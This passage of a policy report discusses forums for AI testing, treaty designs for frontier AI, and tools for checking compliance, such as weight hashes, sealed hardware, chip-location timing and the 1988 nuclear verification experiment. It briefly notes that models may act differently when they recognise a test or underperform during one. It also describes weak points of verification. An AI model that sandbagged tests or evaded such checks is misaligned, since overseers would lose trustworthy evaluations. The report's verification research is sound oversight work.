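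This happens partly because a large forum usually works by consensus, so each additional member can object to more of the text. Secrecy also matters, because the members of a small group can judge one another's security and exclude anyone they distrust. A universal body has to assume that whatever it circulates will reach everybody, so no government will share a realistic hacking test with all 193 member states.

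A small group can make progress, but it does so by leaving out a rival. If the United States and its allies agree without China on how to test models for hacking ability, they will have a better method, but Chinese developers will not have to use it. Beijing may also reject a sound method because China had no part in writing it. The World AI Cooperation Organization could create the same problem in reverse if it adopted tests that Washington had never seen.

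Small groups can also fail. The agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic collapsed even though it had only two parties. The choice of subject can matter as much as the number of members. The Financial Stability Board includes all three powers and still handles sensitive subjects, because its members share a narrow problem and each could lose a great deal if another country's banks failed.

Governments can ease the trade-off by dividing the work. A small group would develop a testing method and publish the parts that are safe to publish, and others would then criticise, translate and adopt it through a wider forum. Chinese testers can already use the British institute's published Inspect software in this way. The arrangement works best if Chinese specialists can comment on a method before it is final, rather than being handed a finished Western standard. Singapore is well suited to host this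 work because it belongs to the institutes' network and has already brought Chinese and Western scientists together on research priorities.

### Matching forums to tasks

How to contain AI agents is one of the less risky subjects for the two sides to discuss, and it suits track-two talks best because no official has to defend the conversation in public. Bessent and his Chinese counterparts could then bring whatever the experts found useful into the official dialogue, which would give the work the political approval that Chan considers essential.

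To build a shared vocabulary for incidents, governments should start with the OECD's format and have the UN panel test it against real cases. The panel has shown it can examine a complicated break-in within two months, and China has no reason to treat it as a Western body. But unless OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give the panel more of their logs, it will be able to explain only what they have already decided to publish.

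APEC could discuss how to test open-weight models before release. Its members have already endorsed "strong security assurance" for these models, and Viet Nam will host the digital ministers in 2027. APEC usually issues voluntary guidance, which could include a short description of what to check before publishing weights. The EU would not be part of the discussion, but it already has its own rules for the most capable open-weight models.

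Countries that buy AI but do not build it need help evaluating it more than they need to join another negotiation. The UN dialogue could collect their questions, and China's organisation and the institutes' network could both train their testers. Some competition between the organisation and the network might even be healthy, provided that both publish their methods and a ministry in Nairobi or Islamabad can compare them.

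None of these forums is fit to test an unreleased model in secret. That work will stay with national agencies and their close allies for now. China and the United States could do it together only under a separate arrangement with its own rules on access and secrecy. The G20 is the weakest candidate for any technical task, but its leaders could still help by adding a sentence to the Miami declaration in support of existing agencies exchanging testing methods. The United States could accept that sentence without agreeing to a new institution, and American, Chinese and EU officials could cite it when asking for permission to meet.

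## What a binding agreement would require and how it could be checked

Governments can exchange testing methods without promising anything. A binding agreement would set duties, let each side check the other's compliance and penalize cheating. No government appears to have proposed a draft for frontier models, so the detailed designs come from researchers.

### Three designs

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would write safety standards, inspect sites and promote peaceful uses of AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology.

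The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, has drafted a full treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity.

Nobody appears to have drafted a treaty limited to tests before release. The closest example is in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), in which states would allow wide deployment of a powerful model only after someone had evaluated its risks to international security and judged them manageable. The other terms in the last column are those such a treaty would most plausibly need.

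| | International AI agency | US-China halt | Release-test treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | The US and its allies, probably without China | The US and China, then as many states as possible | At least the US, China and the EU |
| Main duty | Apply common safety standards to frontier training and release | Stop training above 10²⁴ FLOP and research that leads towards superintelligence | Keep a model off the market until it passes an agreed test |
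| Checks | Company documents, then remote monitoring, then inspections | Inspectors in data centres, chip tracking, interviews and intelligence | Proof of the test, and proof that the model on sale is the one tested |
| Penalty | No access to advanced chips | Sanctions, loss of hardware and, as a last resort, sabotage or military action | Withdrawal of the model and exclusion from the other parties' markets |

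Belfield's agency would grow in stages, from shared evaluations by the existing government institutes to trial inspections of data centres. This gradual pace follows that of the IAEA, which began work in 1957 but had no model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s. To penalise non-compliance, members of a companion treaty would export advanced chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. Because chips go out of date quickly, a country could not rely on a stockpile for long.

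The weak point is China, which Belfield expects to stay outside because of general hostility, its objections to export controls and American fears of espionage. The agency would then have no access to the developers whose testing Washington most wants to check. The penalty would also have little effect on a country that already cannot buy the best chips. Belfield replies that the scheme would at least offer China a way to earn access to those chips. That is a real incentive, but Washington instead tightened its controls in November 2026.

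The draft US-China treaty solves that problem by putting both countries in charge. It would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold for the EU's rules on systemic risk. This would have ruled out training DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared and monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but the draft limits computation because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

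The draft's enforcement has a serious flaw, because the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own data centres. Any party may request a surprise inspection of a suspected site, but the treaty's executive council must approve it by consensus, and the council would at first consist of those two countries. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies and, in the end, on what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. Between two nuclear powers, the threat of such attacks would be either hard to believe or extremely dangerous. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building.

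A release-test treaty would require much less. Research could continue, and nobody would have to count every chip. It resembles what Belfield calls release gate regulation, in which a national regulator authorises a high-risk model on the basis of independent tests. But the treaty would not have prevented the break-ins of 2026, and a government could still give its own intelligence services a model that failed the test.

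### What each side would need to check

Suppose that Washington and Beijing signed a release-test treaty, and a Chinese developer announced that its new closed model had passed. American officials would want answers to four questions, and Chinese officials would ask the same about American models:

1. Has China declared every model that the treaty covers?
2. Is the model on sale the one that took the test?
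3. Did the testers do the test properly?
4. Can China show all this without handing over the model's weights?

A company cannot secretly sell a model to the public, so undeclared models are less of a problem under a testing agreement than under a halt. But Baker and colleagues warn that inspecting only public products would miss models used privately, for example in cyberattacks or disinformation. To find those, inspectors would have to track computing power, checking that known data centres were used only as their owners reported and that no large ones were hidden.

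Finding hidden data centres is the harder part. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight treaty proposals and concluded that the search for hidden chips would fail before the other controls. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but smaller ones are hard to tell from ordinary buildings. Using public sources, Epoch AI located facilities that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to an owner, but some chips could still be at hidden sites. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities, so intelligence agencies could probably find more.

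Ordinary testing cannot answer the second question. *Trusting What You Cannot See* explains that adversarial tests cannot verify which version of a model a company is serving. A dishonest company might also recognise the testers by their questions or internet addresses and give them answers from a safer model.

The usual solution is a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the model's weights. Changing a single weight produces a different hash, but nobody can reconstruct the weights from the hash. Testers could record the hash during the test and compare it with the hash of the model in use. Anyone can already do this with an open-weight model by hashing the published file, but a company with a closed model must also prove that the hash belongs to the model answering its customers.

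Checking that a released model's weights match those tested would not detect changes to the rest of the system. A company could pass the test and then switch off a filter, so the test record would also have to include the filters, instructions and tools around the model. The treaty would have to define which updates required a new test.

A secure test of the right model could still miss a danger, because the science of evaluation is at an early stage, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The two governments would have to agree in advance on how to run the tests, and agreement would be hardest on tests for hacking and biology.

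### Which tools work today

Inspectors, informants and hashes of published weights can be used now. Most tools that would let a state prove its compliance without revealing its secrets are still prototypes or designs.

Inspectors could visit declared data centres immediately, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Scher and Thiergart argue that such physical access can often make up for missing technology. But a count of chips does not show what they are computing, and neither Washington nor Beijing has offered such access. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), no member has ever used it. The right may still deter cheating, but it has not been tested against an unwilling great power.

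Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work need no new technology either. Their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Scher suggests copying the American securities regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Reporting one's own country to a rival is far riskier than reporting an employer, so the draft US-China treaty also offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

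These human sources would have the most trouble checking compliance with the draft treaty's ban on research. Scher cites an analysis which found that developers had produced about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, an amount too small to detect reliably.

Some AI chips already support a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that runs only approved code and hides its data even from the machine's owner. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a way to run a safety test inside one. The developer loads an encrypted model, and the hardware publishes a signed record that ties the result to the hashes of the model and the test. The same method can later link each answer a customer receives to the tested model. Companies compress models to make them cheaper to run, which changes the hash. To keep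 the link to the tested model, the hardware can do the compression itself and record the connection between the two versions. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a similar system that hashes the weights once at startup, so every later record refers to the same model.

This comes closest to answering the second and fourth questions together, but it is not ready for a treaty between rivals. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) finds that commercial use would require the provider's cooperation and a system for managing cryptographic keys, which does not yet exist for AI. A Chinese official would also have to trust the security of an American chip, or an American official the security of a Chinese one. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that chip-based controls that could resist a capable state would take another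 two to five years to develop, although weaker versions might take only months.

Governments could also use chips' response times to check where the chips are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that trusted servers send a chip a message and time its reply. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Governments could build this system for export controls with existing technology and later adapt it to an AI agreement. The system would show where a chip is but not what it is computing, and anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the reply.

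*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device would send the inspecting state a hash of everything that passed, while the owner kept the original data. Inspectors could later pick hashes at random and have the owner submit the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it without showing it to them. If a fraction *p* of the records were false, *k* random checks would find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With 3,200 checks, inspectors would have a 96% chance of catching an owner who had misreported one record in a thousand, however much data the centre handled.

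The design does not require trusting a rival's chips, because simple optical splitters let each side watch what the other's equipment does. Nobody has built the device yet, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months. The device would make it hard to smuggle out the results of secret work, but it would not stop the work itself or help with a data centre that inspectors did not know about.

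A purely mathematical proof would not depend on trusted hardware, but it would be slow. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that full proofs can take hundreds of seconds per question for a model with billions of parameters. Their method checks a small random sample of the model's calculations, which takes only milliseconds but gives statistical confidence instead of a complete proof.

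The remaining option is a secure room with a small group of computers that both sides guard. The developer would bring the model, the testers would bring the test, and only the agreed result would leave. Baker and colleagues list building such clusters among the tasks still to be done. They might suit a release-test treaty better than the more elaborate systems, since so few frontier models come out each year that one or two rooms could handle them. But a test in a secure room doesn't show which model the company sells afterwards, so the treaty would still need some form of hash to check that it is the one tested.

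### The nuclear experiment of 1988

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. More than a decade later, neither had ratified it, and the United States suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. Earthquake sensors abroad could detect each explosion, but the strength of the signal depended on the local rock as well as the size of the blast, so experts disagreed about how powerful the tests were.

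In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each exploded a nuclear device at its own test site while the other's scientists measured the yield, or explosive power. The first test took place in Nevada in August and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, in September. The scientists used earthquake sensors and a more direct method, in which they lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the wave's speed indicated the yield.

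Each side let foreign scientists work at some of its most secret sites, where they learned about the local geology and the size of the explosion, but not how the bomb worked. Equipment so close to a device could have picked up clues to its design, so the two governments negotiated limits on what the equipment could record.

In June 1990 they signed new rules for checking the treaty, and it came into force that December, 16 years after it was first signed. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping to advance arms control. Relations had also been improving for several years, and the two countries had already accepted inspections under a 1987 missile treaty, so the experiment was not the only cause.

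Washington and Beijing could try something similar with an old model whose secrets no longer matter much. The developer would run an agreed test in a sealed environment while visitors from the other country checked the hash and the result. The two sides would then swap roles, and they would find out whether the method worked before either had to rely on it.

The comparison with nuclear testing fails in several places. Yield is a single physical quantity, while a model's score depends on how hard the testers push it, and a model can underperform during a test. A developer can also copy or alter a model the day after it is tested, whereas a nuclear test destroys the bomb. Seismometers can detect a large nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away, but a training run produces no such signal. In 1988 the two governments owned the bombs and had already agreed on a limit, whereas private companies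 now own most frontier models and no agreed limit exists.

### Could either power accept enforceable terms?

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, that neither the United States nor China can currently accept a binding agreement. The United States hosts many of the leading companies and can regulate them at home, so it has no reason to let a treaty constrain them. China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Both countries see AI development as a contest for a decisive national advantage.

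Chatham House adds that governments know too little to enforce such a treaty. Companies control most of the information, and public budgets are far smaller than private ones. Britain gave its AI institute 100 million pounds for two years, less than the big laboratories spend in a week. Countries also no longer agree on what counts as credible evidence, so they would argue about whether anyone had broken the rules.

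Research on verification partly answers the objection about China. Sealed hardware, hashes and secure rooms should eventually let a state prove some claims about a model without revealing its weights. None of these methods can yet withstand a determined government, so the objection still holds, though it may not in a few years. In the meantime, a treaty that relied on inspectors would face that objection.

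The argument about the United States is less convincing. Washington can regulate OpenAI and Anthropic without a treaty, but not DeepSeek. If a Chinese open-weight model gave terrorists useful help with a biological weapon, American law would do little to keep the model out of their hands. Washington therefore has an interest in Chinese restraint, though perhaps not enough to accept limits on its own companies in return.

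Some of the paper's evidence is also out of date. In March 2026, the paper described talks on global AI governance as at a standstill. Trump and Xi have since set up a dialogue, but it has produced no enforceable duty. The paper's central claim that neither Washington nor Beijing has accepted a limit the other could enforce therefore still holds.

### What could change the prospects

Chatham House expects lasting rules to come only after a crisis, when politicians have more to lose from inaction than from cooperation. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as precedents, since both led to fairly quick international cooperation. The milder incidents of 2026 prompted European inquiries and were followed by a plan for a US-China warning line, but not by a binding rule on testing. Such a rule would probably come only after visible harm to many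 people. Even that harm could make agreement less likely if each government blamed the other, and governments that had not prepared tools for checking compliance would have to write a treaty without them.

A change in the American lead could make a treaty more or less attractive to Washington. Scher and Thiergart observe that if the United States stayed well ahead and kept its models from being stolen, it could manage the danger through domestic law, at least for a while. A wide lead therefore makes a treaty less necessary for Washington. If the lead narrowed, Chinese restraint would become more valuable, but any delay would also become more frightening, for the reasons illustrated by the game of testing and skipping. The current lead is measured in months, so Washington could not manage the danger alone for long.

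Faster and less expensive verification would help with China's objection in particular. The fall from minutes to milliseconds that Anchuri and colleagues report and the modest cost of a first network device are both encouraging. But training runs are getting harder to detect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 1,100 in two years and 120 in four, far below what satellites can reliably detect. This matters much more for a halt than for a treaty on public releases.

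The evidence on whether a change of government makes an agreement easier is mixed. Belfield notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control during the Cold War. Moscow dropped many of these objections after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and the 1988 experiment would have been hard to imagine under his predecessors. In the United States, a new president would still need two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and a later president could withdraw from it. The president's party is also a poor predictor of whether talks will continue, since they lapsed under Biden and Trump restarted them.

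Companies could block an agreement under any government. According to Belfield, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because they feared for their trade secrets, and the convention still has no inspection system. AI developers have at least as much to protect. They would be more likely to accept testing in sealed hardware than visits from foreign inspectors, so improving that hardware could also make a treaty easier to ratify.

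### What the European Union could contribute

Europe's strongest physical leverage is ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to produce the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this concentration as one reason governments could feasibly track new AI chips. A treaty based on chip tracking would therefore need Dutch cooperation, and the draft US-China agreement leaves room on its executive council for states with special leverage. But the Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, so the EU could not promise that cooperation by itself.

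A release-test treaty would draw more on European law. The EU can already restrict or recall a model that breaks its rules, and such a treaty would need penalties of this sort. The EU could also try out the checking tools before any treaty existed. The AI Office could ask developers to include a hash of the tested model in their pre-launch reports, then use its power of access to check that the same model was in service. This pilot would show how often ordinary updates change the hash and how much the checks cost. The office has a small safety staff, so it would have to begin with one or two models.

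Chatham House is sceptical of Europe's influence. The EU has few frontier developers, its critics say it regulates without having "skin in the game", and other countries have not copied its AI law as Brussels hoped. But Europe's smaller stake in AI development could be useful for checking a treaty, because European hosts of a secure test room would have less to gain from a stolen model than Washington or Beijing. China might still regard them as American allies, and would probably insist on having its own engineers inspect the room and its machines first.
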